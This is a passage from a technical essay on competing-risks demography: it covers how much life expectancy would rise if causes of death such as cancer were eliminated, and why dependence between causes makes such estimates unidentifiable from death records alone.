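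Some causes of death that are now rare in rich countries were once better targets than cancer. In the United States in 1930, $H_c$ for men was 0.0194 for tuberculosis of the lungs and 0.0186 for cancer. By 1964 the tuberculosis figure had fallen to 0.0012. Tuberculosis killed many people who would otherwise have lived for decades, so its decline added a lot to life expectancy.

Women who died in childbirth were also young. Keyfitz writes that eliminating these deaths lengthened life even more than eliminating tuberculosis did, but his table does not support this for the average woman. In 1930, $H_c$ for women was 0.0089 for maternal deaths and 0.0190 for tuberculosis. He may still be right about the years gained by each woman saved.

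Between 1930 and 1964, the total $H$ for American men fell from 0.327 to 0.207. Keyfitz concluded that medical progress had diminishing returns. Earlier discoveries had dealt with diseases whose victims would otherwise have lived a long time, and the causes that remained killed people at similar ages.

This is consistent with the Japanese case, where progress against other diseases made a cure for cancer more valuable. Removing one cause of death increases the gain from removing another, as long as the two are independent. Among American men, $H_c$ for cancer rose from 0.0186 in 1930 to 0.0302 in 1964, though these figures do not separate the effect of longer lives from that of more cancer. But medicine had already removed many of the causes that killed the young, so removing the next one was likely to save people who were already old.

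### The average gain and the gain per person rescued

A gain of three years in life expectancy does not mean that everyone lives three years longer. People who would have died of something else get nothing from a cure for cancer. All of the gain goes to those who would have died of cancer, so

$$\text{average gain} = \text{share who would die of the cause} \times \text{average extra years for each of them}$$

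The share is the crude probability of dying of the cause over a whole lifetime. If causes are independent, the exact formula is

$$e_{0,-c} - e_0 = \int_0^\infty S(x)\,\mu_c(x)\,e_{-c}(x)\,dx$$

where $e_{0,-c}$ is life expectancy at birth without cause $c$ and $e_{-c}(x)$ is remaining life expectancy at age $x$ without it. This differs from the formula for $H_c e_0$ in only one way. Here the people rescued can never die of cause $c$ afterwards. In the example with constant hazards, B kills 25 percent of people, and each would live another $1/0.015 = 66.7$ years without it. A quarter of 66.7 is 16.7, the same gain as before.

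At US death rates for 1999–2001, a newborn had a 22 percent chance of eventually dying of cancer, according to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*. Eliminating cancer would add a little over 3 years to life expectancy. This is an average of about 14 extra years for each person who would have died of cancer and none for the other 78 percent. Eliminating heart disease would add almost 4 years, because more people die of it (31 percent), though the gain for each person saved would be similar, at just under 13 years.

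The contrast is greater for a cause that kills a few people young. At 2024 death rates, an American man of 20 can expect to live another 57 years. If a disease killed one man in a hundred at that age, preventing it would add less than 0.6 years to life expectancy, but the men saved would gain 57 years on average.

The average gain also depends on the ages of the people counted. Life expectancy at birth describes newborns, but a cure would reach people of all ages. Gandjour averaged the gain over everyone living in Germany and found 2.66 years, compared with 3.25 at birth. The average German had about 39 years left, so this is an increase of nearly 7 percent in remaining life expectancy.

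The gain can look much larger when it is added up for a whole country. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, projects 30.7 million cancer deaths in the United States from 2030 to 2064 if death rates stay at their 2023 level. It estimates that these deaths would take 380 million years of life, or about 12 years each. If cancer deaths fell steadily to zero during the 2030s, people would gain 339 million of those years, or about one year for each person in the projected 2030 population. The paper values each year at $580,000, a figure based on US government practice, for a total benefit of $197 trillion.

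Philipson and colleagues never mention competing causes by name, but they allow for them. They assign each person saved from cancer the remaining life expectancy for someone of that age in United Nations projections, which reflect deaths from all causes. They then reduce this number using survival rates for patients with breast, colorectal, prostate and lung cancer, since people who have had cancer tend to die sooner than others of their age.

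Their method still differs from a cause-deleted life table. The United Nations projections include cancer deaths, so the people rescued can die of cancer later, even though the scenario eliminates it. The survival rates count some of these deaths again, because cancer killed many of the patients who died early. Both choices make the gain per person too low, although some reduction would be reasonable if former patients are also more likely to die of other diseases.

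The paper's results for partial cures also differ from those of a cause-deleted life table. With a 15-year transition, Philipson and colleagues value a 50 percent reduction in cancer deaths at $91 trillion and complete elimination at $183 trillion, exactly twice as much before rounding. In a cause-deleted life table, removing the second half of a cause adds more to life expectancy than removing the first. With the constant hazards used above, halving B adds 7.1 years, and removing the rest adds another 9.5.

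## What removing a cause means when causes are dependent

All the estimates of what a cure for cancer would add to life expectancy assume that people saved from cancer then die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else their age. That is often doubtful. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so a person saved from lung cancer is more likely than average to have a heart attack. If many of the people saved are like this, a cause-deleted life table overstates the gain. Nobody can correct the table from death records alone, because independent and dependent causes can produce exactly the same records.

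### Latent lifetimes

Statisticians often use the name latent lifetimes for Birnbaum's potential lifetimes, the times at which each cause would kill a person. With two causes, A and B, these are $X_A$ and $X_B$. If A kills someone at 60, we learn only that $X_B$ was later than 60.

The function that describes both lifetimes together is

$$H(s,t) = P(X_A > s,\ X_B > t)$$

The chance of surviving both causes to age $t$ is $H(t,t)$, which is the ordinary survival curve $S(t)$. The chance of surviving to $t$ with A deleted is $H(0,t)$, because A then imposes no condition. The causes are independent if $H(s,t) = H(s,0)\,H(0,t)$ for every $s$ and $t$.

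Under positive dependence, people at high risk from one cause tend to be at high risk from the other. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (Van Baardewijk, Garmo and colleagues, 2013) mentions two reasons for dependence. Two diseases may share molecular pathways, or an unmeasured feature of people's surroundings or habits may affect both. The paper also notes that almost everyone who writes about dependent causes implicitly attributes the dependence to unmeasured differences between individuals. Such a difference is called frailty when it raises or lowers several risks at once.

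### A population with two kinds of people

Suppose half of a population is robust and faces a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year from cause A and 1 percent a year from cause B. The other half is frail and faces 4 percent a year from each. Within each half the two causes are independent, and there are no other causes of death.

The robust live 50 years on average and the frail 12.5, so life expectancy is 31.25 years. Deleting A halves the total hazard in both groups. The robust then live 100 years on average and the frail 25, which raises life expectancy to 62.5 years.

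Now suppose an analyst has complete records of when people died and of what, but doesn't know that there are two groups. The survival curve for the whole population is

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.02t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.08t}$$

At every age, half of the deaths are from A. An analyst who assumes independence therefore deletes A by raising the survival curve to the power of one half, and calculates life expectancy as

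$$\int_0^\infty \sqrt{S(t)}\,dt = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\int_0^\infty e^{-0.01t}\sqrt{1+e^{-0.06t}}\;dt$$

Expanding the second square root as a power series and integrating each term gives

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1+\frac{1}{14}-\frac{1}{104}+\frac{1}{304}-\frac{1}{640}+\cdots\right) \approx 75.2$$

The analyst concludes that deleting A would add 44 years, but it would add only 31.25, so the estimate is about 41 percent too high.

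### Why better records would not help

The analyst's answer would be correct for a different population, in which everyone is alike, A and B are independent, and the hazard rate from each cause starts at 2.5 percent a year and gradually falls towards 1 percent. If that rate always equals the average hazard among the survivors of the mixed population, the same number of people die of each cause at every age in both populations. But deleting A raises life expectancy to 75.2 years in the uniform population and to 62.5 in the mixed one.

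Tsiatis proved in 1975 that any recorded pattern of times and causes of death can be reproduced exactly by some model with independent latent lifetimes.

The proof constructs the model. Take the observed hazard rates $\mu_A(t)$ and $\mu_B(t)$, measured among people whom neither cause has yet killed. Then invent two independent lifetimes that have these hazard rates:

$$P(X_A > t) = e^{-\int_0^t \mu_A(u)\,du}, \qquad P(X_B > t) = e^{-\int_0^t \mu_B(u)\,du}$$

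Since they are independent, the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each, which is the observed survival curve $S(t)$. Deaths from A then occur at the rate $S(t)\,\mu_A(t)$, as in the records, and the same goes for B. The construction works for any number of causes.

Dependent models that fit are just as easy to find. For the people whom A killed at 60, the values of $X_B$ could all be 61, or all 90, or anything else above 60, and the records would be the same. Yet deleting A would give these people one more year if the values are all 61 and thirty more if they are all 90. A larger sample would not show which model is right, because Tsiatis already assumed that the observed pattern was known perfectly.

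Researchers had often assumed that causes were independent, found that their model fitted the observed deaths well, and taken the fit as support for the assumption. Tsiatis pointed out that a good fit is no evidence of independence, because an independent model can always fit. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, credit the theorem to both Tsiatis and the statistician David Cox.

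### Which way the error goes

The analyst's estimate is too high because A and B both kill frail people faster. With both causes present, the frail make up 4.7 percent of those alive after 50 years. Without A, more of them would survive, and they would make up 18.2 percent. The average hazard rate from B would then be 1.55 percent a year, but the analyst uses the 1.14 percent in the records.

The same thing happens whenever frailty multiplies both risks by the same factor. Suppose a person with frailty $z$ faces hazard rates $z\,a(t)$ from A and $z\,b(t)$ from B. The observed hazard from B at age $t$ is $b(t)$ times the average frailty of the people still alive. A removes people with high $z$ faster than people with low $z$, so deleting A raises that average at every later age. The observed hazard from B is therefore lower than the hazard from B would be without A, and a calculation based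 on it overestimates survival. The error vanishes only if everyone has the same $z$.

If B accounts for a constant share $r$ of the hazard, a short algebraic proof also shows that the analyst's survival estimate is never below the true value. Let $p$ be one person's chance of surviving both causes to some age. That person's chance of surviving B alone is $p^r$, so the true value for the population is the average of $p^r$. The analyst instead averages $p$ first and then raises the result to the power $r$. Because $r$ is between 0 and 1, $p^r$ is concave in $p$, so by Jensen's inequality the analyst's estimate is at least as large as the true value.

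In the two-group population, the robust have a 36.8 percent chance of surviving both causes for 50 years, and the frail have a 1.8 percent chance. The square roots of these chances are 60.7 and 13.5 percent, which average 37.1 percent. Averaging the two chances before taking the square root gives 19.3 percent, and the square root of that is 43.9 percent.

Dependence can also make the survival estimate too low. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, divided an imaginary population into five equal groups whose hazards from the cause of interest were in the ratio 1 to 5. When groups with a higher hazard from that cause also had a higher hazard from competing causes, assuming independence gave estimates of 48 and 31.2 percent for true survival probabilities of 40 and 20 percent. When the groups most at risk from the cause of interest were least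 at risk from competing causes, the estimates were 31.8 and 8.7 percent. They tried many such populations and found large errors only when the competing causes removed many people and the two hazards were closely related.

Tsiatis's example, $H(s,t) = e^{-0.1s-0.2t-\delta st}$, also has negative dependence: people who would resist one cause for a long time tend to die early of the other. With $\delta = 0.02$, someone exposed only to the first cause would live 10 units of time on average, but the usual calculation gives 5.5.

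So an analyst with good reason to think that frailty affects both causes alike knows the direction of the error but not its size.

### Bounds without independence

In 1976 Arthur Peterson worked out the bounds that death records place on the risk from a single cause if one assumes nothing about dependence between causes. Bedford and Meilijson restated and refined these bounds in *A characterization of marginal distributions of (possibly dependent) lifetime variables* (1997).

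Suppose again that A disappears. In the worst case, B kills each of the people saved almost immediately, and the survival curve stays where it was. In the best case, B never kills any of them, and the only deaths are the ones B already causes in the records. The true survival curve must lie between the two:

$$S(t)\ \le\ P(X_B > t)\ \le\ 1 - \text{share of people observed to die of B by } t$$

In the two-group population, between 19.3 and 59.7 percent would therefore survive 50 years without A. The bounds on life expectancy are useless, since deleting A might add nothing to it or might make half the population immortal.

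Some curves between the bounds are impossible, because the number of people whom A killed in the records and whom B would otherwise have killed by age $t$ cannot fall as $t$ increases. Bedford and Meilijson, who credit this condition to Martin Crowder, found exactly which curves remain possible. They also showed that if one assumes B alone would kill at a constant rate, the records restrict that rate to an interval, which may be empty.

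No constant rate for B fits the records of the two-group population. The average hazard from B starts at 2.5 percent a year, so a constant rate would have to be at least that high. At most 2.35 percent of people would then survive 150 years with B as the sole cause. But in the records, 2.49 percent survive that long with both causes, and survival with B alone can't be lower than that. So the records exclude some descriptions of B, even though they can't establish independence.

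Getting narrower bounds requires an assumption about the people saved. Slud and Rubinstein proposed comparing the hazard rate from B among people whom A would already have killed with the rate at the same age among people whom neither cause has killed. If the ratio of the first to the second is always 1, the usual method gives the right answer. Peterson's bounds correspond to ratios of zero and infinity. Someone who knows the subject may be able to argue for a range in between.

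| Hazard from B among people saved from A, relative to people alive in the records | Share surviving 50 years without A | Life expectancy without A |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (B kills them at once) | 19.3% | 31.25 |
| Twice as high | 35.2% | 51.5 |
| The same | 43.9% | 75.2 |
| Half as high | 50.6% | 124 |
| Zero (B never kills them) | 59.7% | No limit |

These are the results for the two-group population, where the true values are 37.1 percent and 62.5 years. The true ratio begins at about 1.4, peaks at about 1.8 and then falls back towards 1. An analyst who judged that the ratio was between 1 and 2 would get a life expectancy of 51.5 to 75.2 years, a wide range but one that includes the true value.

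Slud and Rubinstein also applied the method to 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lungs. They estimated what share would have survived 51 months if heart attacks had been the only danger. Peterson's bounds were 17.4 and 43.1 percent. Assuming a ratio between one half and two narrowed them to 25.7 and 35.8 percent, and assuming independence gave 31.0 percent.

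### Sensitivity analysis with copulas

A more common approach today is to assume a complete description of the dependence and see how the answer changes with it. The tool for this is a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Here its inputs are the chances of surviving each cause alone, and its output is the chance of surviving both:

$$S(t) = C\big(S_A(t),\,S_B(t)\big)$$

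Independence corresponds to the copula $C(u,v) = uv$. Adatorwovor, Latouche and Fine (2021), in *A Parametric Approach to Relaxing the Independence Assumption in Relative Survival Analysis*, use two others, one of which is the Clayton copula:

$$C(u,v) = \left(u^{-\theta}+v^{-\theta}-1\right)^{-1/\theta}$$

The larger $\theta$ is, the stronger the positive dependence. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the formula turns into $uv$.

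Once someone has chosen a copula, the records are enough to work backwards to the survival curve for each cause. In the two-group population A and B look identical in the records, so $S_A$ and $S_B$ must be equal, and solving the Clayton formula gives

$$S_B(t) = \left(\frac{1+S(t)^{-\theta}}{2}\right)^{-1/\theta}$$

Choosing $\theta$ sensibly is easier with an interpretable measure of dependence, usually Kendall's tau. For two people picked at random, tau is the chance that one has both the longer $X_A$ and the longer $X_B$, minus the chance that one has the longer $X_A$ and the other has the longer $X_B$. It is 0 under independence and 1 if the rankings always agree. In the two-group population it is 0.18.

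With a tau of 0, the life expectancy without A is 75.2 years, as before. The Clayton copula gives 54.8 years with a tau of 0.18 and 46.1 with a tau of one third. So even an analyst who knew the correct strength of dependence would be wrong by almost eight years, this time underestimating life expectancy. The Clayton copula keeps the two causes dependent at all ages, whereas in the two-group population nearly everyone who lives a long time is robust, and among the robust the causes are independent. Two copulas can have the same overall strength of dependence but differ in the ages at which it matters, so a sensitivity analysis should vary the type of copula as well as $\theta$.

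Much of the recent work of this kind uses data from cancer registries, which often lack reliable information on causes of death. Epidemiologists instead compare the patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population. If 60 percent of patients are alive after five years and life tables predict 80 percent, they divide 60 by 80 and estimate that 75 percent would have survived if cancer had been the only possible cause of death. This calculation is valid only if death from cancer and death from other causes are independent. Adatorwovor and colleagues see reason to doubt this, since people with breast, prostate and some other cancers die of heart disease and stroke more often than the general population does.

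They therefore fix a copula in advance, assume a flexible mathematical form for the timing of cancer deaths, and fit that form to the registry data. Then they repeat the calculation for other strengths of dependence. They tried this on French breast cancer data.

Laverny, Grafféo and Giorgi (2025), in *Non-parametric estimation of net survival under dependence between death causes*, dropped the assumption about the timing of cancer deaths. Their method adapts the standard estimator for registry data, which gives extra weight to patients who are still alive at ages when other causes have killed many people like them. Under independence, these weights come directly from population life tables. With any other copula, they also depend on the chance of surviving cancer, which the method is meant to estimate, so it calculates the two together in small time steps. The method works with any copula,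 and the choice made an important difference in their simulations and in an application to colorectal cancer. But the method can't identify the right one, because the dependence is, in their words, "completely unattainable from our observations".

Death records alone can't show how causes depend on each other, but extra information about individuals can. If the records for the two-group population listed who was frail, the analyst could delete A in each group separately, average the results and get 62.5 years. Heckman and Honoré showed that recorded characteristics can sometimes reveal the dependence even when they don't explain all of it. Their result requires that the characteristics affect the risks in one of two standard ways, for instance by multiplying the hazard rates. Van Baardewijk and colleagues obtain exact formulas by assuming that dependence comes only from differences between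 individuals. Both approaches replace independence with a weaker assumption that still has to be defended.

### Does the question have an answer?

Some statisticians think the trouble lies in latent lifetimes themselves. In 1978, Prentice, Kalbfleisch, Peterson and three others objected that these lifetimes have no physical interpretation, rest on unwarranted assumptions and can't be identified from data. For example, it is unclear what it would mean to say that a man who died of a stroke at 60 would otherwise have died of cancer at 74. They recommended working with the observed hazard rate for each cause, because it doesn't require assumptions about a world in which the other causes don't exist.

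Van Baardewijk and colleagues repeat a related worry, that two diseases might share biochemical pathways so that nobody could eliminate one without the other. The figure for one cause alone would then describe a situation that can't arise.

Many researchers have followed the advice to stick to what happens in the real world. For example, *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) argues for modelling crude probabilities, which are also what a patient deciding about treatment normally needs. But *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* (Syriopoulou, Mozumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that crude probabilities are less suitable for comparing cancer survival between countries, because a country where more people die of heart disease will have fewer cancer deaths for that reason alone.

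Crude probabilities can also mislead about treatments. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) analyses an old trial of estrogen for prostate cancer. Over five years, 26 of the 125 men on a high dose died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of the 127 on placebo. But 63 of the men on estrogen died of something else, compared with 54 on placebo, so each group had 89 deaths. A drug that instantly killed everyone who took it would prevent every death from prostate cancer, so the lower number of cancer deaths on estrogen may mean that it slowed the cancer, or that it killed some men before they could die of the cancer.

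To separate the two explanations, we have to ask how estrogen would affect prostate cancer deaths if the men could not die of anything else. Young and colleagues define this effect in terms of a hypothetical intervention that eliminates other deaths. That definition is precise only if we can specify the intervention, and they admit that it is hard to imagine one that eliminates death from all other causes.

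Prentice and colleagues had already made a similar point. They argued that asking what death rates would be after removing a cause is not a well-posed question until someone specifies how the cause is removed. They thought that existing data can then sometimes support a sensible extrapolation. The two sides therefore disagree less than it might seem, and neither thinks that "without A" describes a single situation.

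In the two-group population, the gain in life expectancy depends heavily on how A is removed. If a vaccine prevents A and has no other effect, life expectancy rises from 31.25 to 62.5 years. If doctors instead cure people who develop A, but the illness leaves them with twice their previous hazard from B, it rises only to 46.9 years. If the frail half were frail because of their diet, and a change of diet eliminates A and also lowers their hazard from B to that of the robust, life expectancy rises to 100 years. The death records before the change are the same in all three cases, and nobody dies of A afterwards in any of them.

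A cause-deleted life table estimates the effect of an intervention like the vaccine, and the estimate is correct only if the causes are independent. To estimate the effect of the cure or the diet, the analyst would need evidence about how the intervention affects B.

Even with a well-defined intervention, Young and colleagues need further assumptions that no data can test. The most demanding is that patients with the same recorded history have the same prospects with prostate cancer whether or not something else kills them. The estrogen trial recorded the men's health only at the start, so the analysis couldn't account for men who became frailer later.

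Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2020) divide the treatment into components so that they don't have to imagine an intervention that prevents death. One component of estrogen therapy would act on the cancer and a second on the other causes of death. They then ask what would happen if men received only the first. A drug company could try to make a drug with only that component and test it in an ordinary trial, in which some of the men would still die of heart disease.

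## How far real causes of death depend on one another

Keyfitz thought the standard estimates of the gain from deleting a cause of death are upper limits, because people saved from cancer would be more susceptible than average to heart disease and other illnesses. He had no figures for how much more susceptible they would be. Tsiatis's theorem shows that this can't be estimated from times and causes of death alone, so researchers have had to find out more about the people who died or make assumptions about how mortality changes over time.

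### Other diseases on the death certificate

A death certificate names one underlying cause, but doctors often list other conditions too. If a man with diabetes dies of a heart attack, the diabetes might have killed him later had he survived. In *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death*, Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues (1999) used these extra entries to correct the standard figures for the Netherlands.

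They sampled 5,975 death certificates from 1990, leaving out deaths from accidents and other external causes. They counted a second condition as a competing cause only if it had arisen independently of the underlying cause, was long-lasting, and could eventually have led to death. Pneumonia brought on by lung cancer did not count, because deleting the cancer would also have prevented the pneumonia. Obesity and high blood pressure counted because they can lead to fatal diseases. The sample contained 2,762 competing causes, or about 46 for every 100 deaths.

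People who had died of cancer tended to have the fewest competing causes. The largest category of these causes was mixed, with diabetes and dementia the most common conditions in it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that the death certificate listed a condition from this category were 2.5 times as high for people who died of cardiovascular disease as for people who died of cancer, and 4.6 times as high for people who died of respiratory disease.

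Mackenbach and colleagues then treated these ratios as ratios of future risk. In their revised life tables, the risk of dying from the mixed category is 2.5 times as high for people saved from cardiovascular disease as for people saved from cancer. A stroke patient's heart disease makes no difference here, because deleting cardiovascular disease removes both stroke and heart disease.

| Cause deleted | Years gained, standard method | Years gained, with competing causes | Years gained, if the extra risk fades |
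|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | | | |
| Cancer | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 4.93 | 4.02 | 4.34 |
| Respiratory disease | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Other diseases | 2.51 | 1.91 | 2.15 |
| **Women** | | | |
| Cancer | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 4.52 | 3.37 | 3.71 |
| Respiratory disease | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Other diseases | 2.76 | 1.92 | 2.16 |

The correction lowers the gain from deleting cardiovascular disease by 18 percent for men and 25 percent for women, and it halves the gain from deleting respiratory disease. Cardiovascular disease is clearly a better target than cancer under the standard method, but the two are about equal after the correction.

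The figures for cancer stay the same only because Mackenbach and colleagues used cancer as their baseline. They had death certificates but no comparable records for the living, so they couldn't tell whether people who die of cancer are sicker than others of their age. Keyfitz's claim about cancer therefore remains untested. If he was right, even the corrected figures are too high.

The correction also assumes that the extra risk lasts for the rest of a person's life, another 8 to 15 years on average. If the extra risk instead shrinks by 10 percent a year, as in the last column of the table, cardiovascular disease moves slightly ahead of cancer again.

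A second condition can also increase the gain from deleting a disease. If heart disease hastened the death of someone whose certificate gives lung disease as the underlying cause, deleting heart disease would help that person too. To see how large this effect could be, Mackenbach and colleagues assumed that deleting a disease would save everyone whose certificate listed it, even if the underlying cause was something else. This assumption greatly overstates the benefit, yet the gain from deleting cardiovascular disease rose only to 4.55 years for men and 3.85 for women, still below the standard figures.

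A more serious worry is that doctors may leave more conditions off the death certificate for some underlying causes than for others, though Mackenbach and colleagues saw no reason to think so. A doctor certifying an obvious death from cancer, for example, may not mention mild diabetes. In that case, cancer patients look healthier on their certificates than they were, and the correction for cardiovascular disease is too large.

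### Differences that nobody records

Death certificates can list only conditions that a doctor knew about. People also differ in their genes, habits and surroundings. In *Cancer Rates over Age, Time and Place*, Vaupel and Yashin (1986) worked out how such differences would affect cancer statistics.

In their simplest model, some people are susceptible to a cancer and everyone else is immune. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of survivors at age $x$ who are susceptible, and $\mu_c(x)$ their hazard rate from the cancer. The hazard rate in the statistics is then $\pi(x)\,\mu_c(x)$. The susceptible share changes with age according to

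$$\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} = \frac{\pi(0)}{1-\pi(0)}\; e^{-\int_0^x \mu_c(a)\,da}\; e^{-\int_0^x \left[\mu_s(a)-\mu_i(a)\right]da}$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_i$ are the hazard rates from all other causes for susceptible and immune people.

If those two rates are equal, the last factor is 1, and other causes of death have no effect on the cancer rate. So cancer and heart disease can be independent even if people differ enormously in their risk of cancer. Cancer and other causes of death are dependent only if people at high risk of cancer also have an unusually high or low risk of dying of something else.

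If people susceptible to cancer also die faster of other causes, progress against those causes raises the recorded cancer rate, just as deleting A raised the average hazard from B in the earlier population of robust and frail people. The recorded rate can rise even while each person's risk falls. If everyone's hazard from B fell by a tenth when A was deleted, the recorded hazard from B after 50 years would still rise from 1.14 to 1.46 percent a year.

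There is some evidence that this happens. Vaupel and Yashin note that countries with high cancer rates at given ages tend to have low death rates from other causes. We would expect this pattern if other diseases often kill the people most at risk of cancer. But countries also differ in diet, smoking and how well doctors identify causes of death, and Vaupel and Yashin claim only that selection may be part of the explanation.

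They also describe an analysis of lung cancer deaths among white Americans, in which models with large differences between people fitted much better than models without them. A good fit can prove little, though, because in the same analysis two quite different formulas for how risk rises with age fitted total mortality almost equally well.

### Did progress against heart disease hide progress against cancer?

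President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and many people later concluded that the war had failed. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer was 198.7 per 100,000 Americans in 1973 and 198.6 in 2000. Over the same period, mortality from cardiovascular disease fell dramatically. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, argue that this decline may partly explain why cancer mortality did not fall, because heart patients who survived were then at risk of dying of cancer.

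A 2004 draft of the same paper by Honoré and Lleras-Muney describes the calculation in detail. They used US death rates for people over 45 in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and analysed white men, white women, black men and black women separately. They first tried Peterson's bounds, which assume nothing about the dependence between causes of death. These bounds were too wide to show whether the chance of surviving cancer had gone up or down.

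They then assumed that, between 1970 and a later year, progress multiplied everyone's latent time to death from cancer by one number and everyone's latent time to death from cardiovascular disease by another. The two lifetimes may depend on each other in any way, as long as the underlying pattern stays the same over time. Deaths from everything else must still be independent of both. For each pair of multipliers, a computer checks whether any joint distribution of the two lifetimes could have produced the deaths recorded in both years. The pairs that pass give the bounds.

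These bounds were very narrow. If causes of death are assumed to be independent, the time to death from cancer rose between 1970 and 2000 by about 6 percent for white men, 9 percent for white women and 2 percent for black men and women. Without that assumption, it rose by about 10 percent for men and 15 to 20 percent for women.

The estimates changed most for lung cancer. Assuming independence, the time to death from lung cancer fell in all four groups, by up to 15 percent. Without that assumption, it rose by about 17 percent for white men and 13 percent for white women. One would expect the assumption to distort the estimates most for lung cancer, because smoking also causes other fatal diseases.

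The estimates for cardiovascular disease changed much less. Honoré and Lleras-Muney attribute this to how common it was as a cause of death. Cardiovascular disease killed more than half of the people in their 1970 data, so it could remove a large share of those at risk of cancer, whereas cancer removed relatively few of those at risk of heart disease. Dependence therefore distorts the trend for a small cause more than for a large one.

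Progress against cancer still made only a modest difference to survival. According to the fitted model, the chance that a white man would live past 75 rose from 40.8 percent in 1970 to 64.6 percent in 2000. Without any progress against cancer, it would have reached 62.3 percent.

Separate evidence supports the idea that competing deaths can hide progress against cancer. Between 1973 and the early 2000s, cancer mortality fell by more than half among people under 20 and by a fifth among those aged 20 to 44. Few people die of heart disease at those ages, so competing deaths could not hide much progress. But children and old people get different cancers, and doctors may have become better at treating childhood cancers.

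The narrow bounds depend heavily on the assumption about progress. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney stopped assuming that a single multiplier described cardiovascular disease, the bounds for cancer typically ran from halving the time to death to more than doubling it. Eleven of the twelve ranges were consistent with no change. The estimates for black Americans also shifted when they grouped the causes of death differently. Kim (2023) re-examined the trends with more data and a different method of calculating bounds, and found different patterns. It is therefore plausible that falling heart disease hid some progress against cancer, but how much is still uncertain.

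### When people respond to a cure

The dependence discussed so far comes from differences between people that exist before anyone removes a cause. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) considers dependence that arises because removing a cause changes how people behave. Someone who expects to die of malaria soon has little reason to worry about a disease that might kill them in thirty years. If malaria disappears, they have more reason to avoid the other disease.

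The constant hazards used earlier, 1.5 percent a year for A and 0.5 percent for B, show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose that some effort, such as a better diet, would cut the hazard from B to 0.4 percent. This adds 2.6 years to life expectancy while A is present, but 50 once A is gone, because B is then the only cause of death. If people respond to the deletion of A by making the effort, life expectancy rises to 250 years instead of 200.

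Contrary to Keyfitz's conclusion, the standard calculation understates the gain if people respond as Dow and colleagues describe, because the hazard from the remaining causes is then lower than the life table assumes. Dow and colleagues argue that judging a health programme only by deaths from its target disease may seriously underestimate its benefits.

An earlier working paper, *Applying the competing-risks model to multi-cause mortality*, argues further that because nobody can die twice, people should direct their effort at the most immediate dangers, rather than at causes unlikely to kill them first, until the risks from different causes are about equal. By this reasoning, a campaign against just one disease may not be hopeless in a country where several are equally deadly, because it would also give people a reason to do more about the others.

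*Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, another early working paper, uses data on vaccination against tetanus in newborns under the Expanded Programme on Immunization, an international campaign. Tetanus is a good test case because the vaccine does not protect against the other infections that kill babies. If vaccinated families also do more to prevent those infections, a change in behaviour is a natural explanation.

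Other explanations are possible. Parents who accept a vaccine may be more careful to begin with, and a clinic visit may bring advice and treatment for other problems. Separating these explanations would require comparing families who were offered the vaccine with similar families who were not, and knowing what else the clinics provided.

The effect also depends on what people can do about the remaining causes. Parents can boil water or take a sick child to a doctor, but an 85-year-old man saved from cancer has fewer ways to protect himself from heart failure and dementia. The incentive that Dow and colleagues describe applies most clearly to precautions that protect only against the remaining causes. Some precautions also protect against the cause that was removed. If people avoid smoking mainly because they fear lung cancer, a cure could lead more of them to smoke, and deaths from heart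 disease would rise.

### Ageing as a shared cause

Keyfitz also worried that the causes of death listed in medical statistics may not be distinct. Cancer and heart disease are listed separately, but if both are merely different effects of ageing in the body's cells, he wrote, eradicating one may make little difference, and the proper target is ageing. More generally, each cause that statisticians recognise may be a mixture of deeper ones, so acting on a recognised cause would affect the deeper ones only indirectly and inefficiently.

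Whether this makes the standard figures wrong depends on how ageing works. Suppose first that everyone ages at the same speed, and that ageing raises the hazard from each disease separately. The shared age pattern does not by itself make the causes dependent, and the life table already allows for it by using the hazard rates at each age.

Differences in how fast people age are a form of frailty. People who get cancer at 65 may have bodies more like those of average 75-year-olds, in which case, without cancer, they would die of something else sooner than the life table predicts. In the extreme case, the body fails at a certain point whatever happens, and the disease on the death certificate is only a label for that failure. Deleting cancer would then add almost nothing to life expectancy, because another disease would kill the same person at nearly the same time.

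Mackenbach and colleagues found that people who died of different diseases at the same age also differed in the other conditions they had. This doesn't easily fit the extreme case, in which every disease is just a label for the same failure, but it is compatible with people ageing at different speeds.

### Removing a risk factor

Ageing is an unusually broad shared cause. Narrower ones, such as smoking and obesity, are easier to change. A risk-deleted life table shows how survival would change without them. It works like a cause-deleted table, except that it removes the share of all deaths at each age that epidemiologists attribute to the risk factor, whichever disease the death certificate lists.

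*Interpreting the Morbidity Gap* (Morton, 2026) gives an example with an invented population and risk factor. The factor is responsible for up to 18 percent of deaths at older ages, about the share of all US deaths that cancer caused in the 1970s. Removing it raises life expectancy by only 1.7 years, from 83.6 to 85.3.

The reason is that adult mortality rises so steeply with age. In Morton's population, the part of the hazard rate that grows with age is proportional to $e^{0.105a}$, so it doubles every 6.6 years. Removing a fraction $f$ of deaths at every age therefore has the same effect as making everyone younger by

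$$d = \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{0.105}\ \text{years}$$

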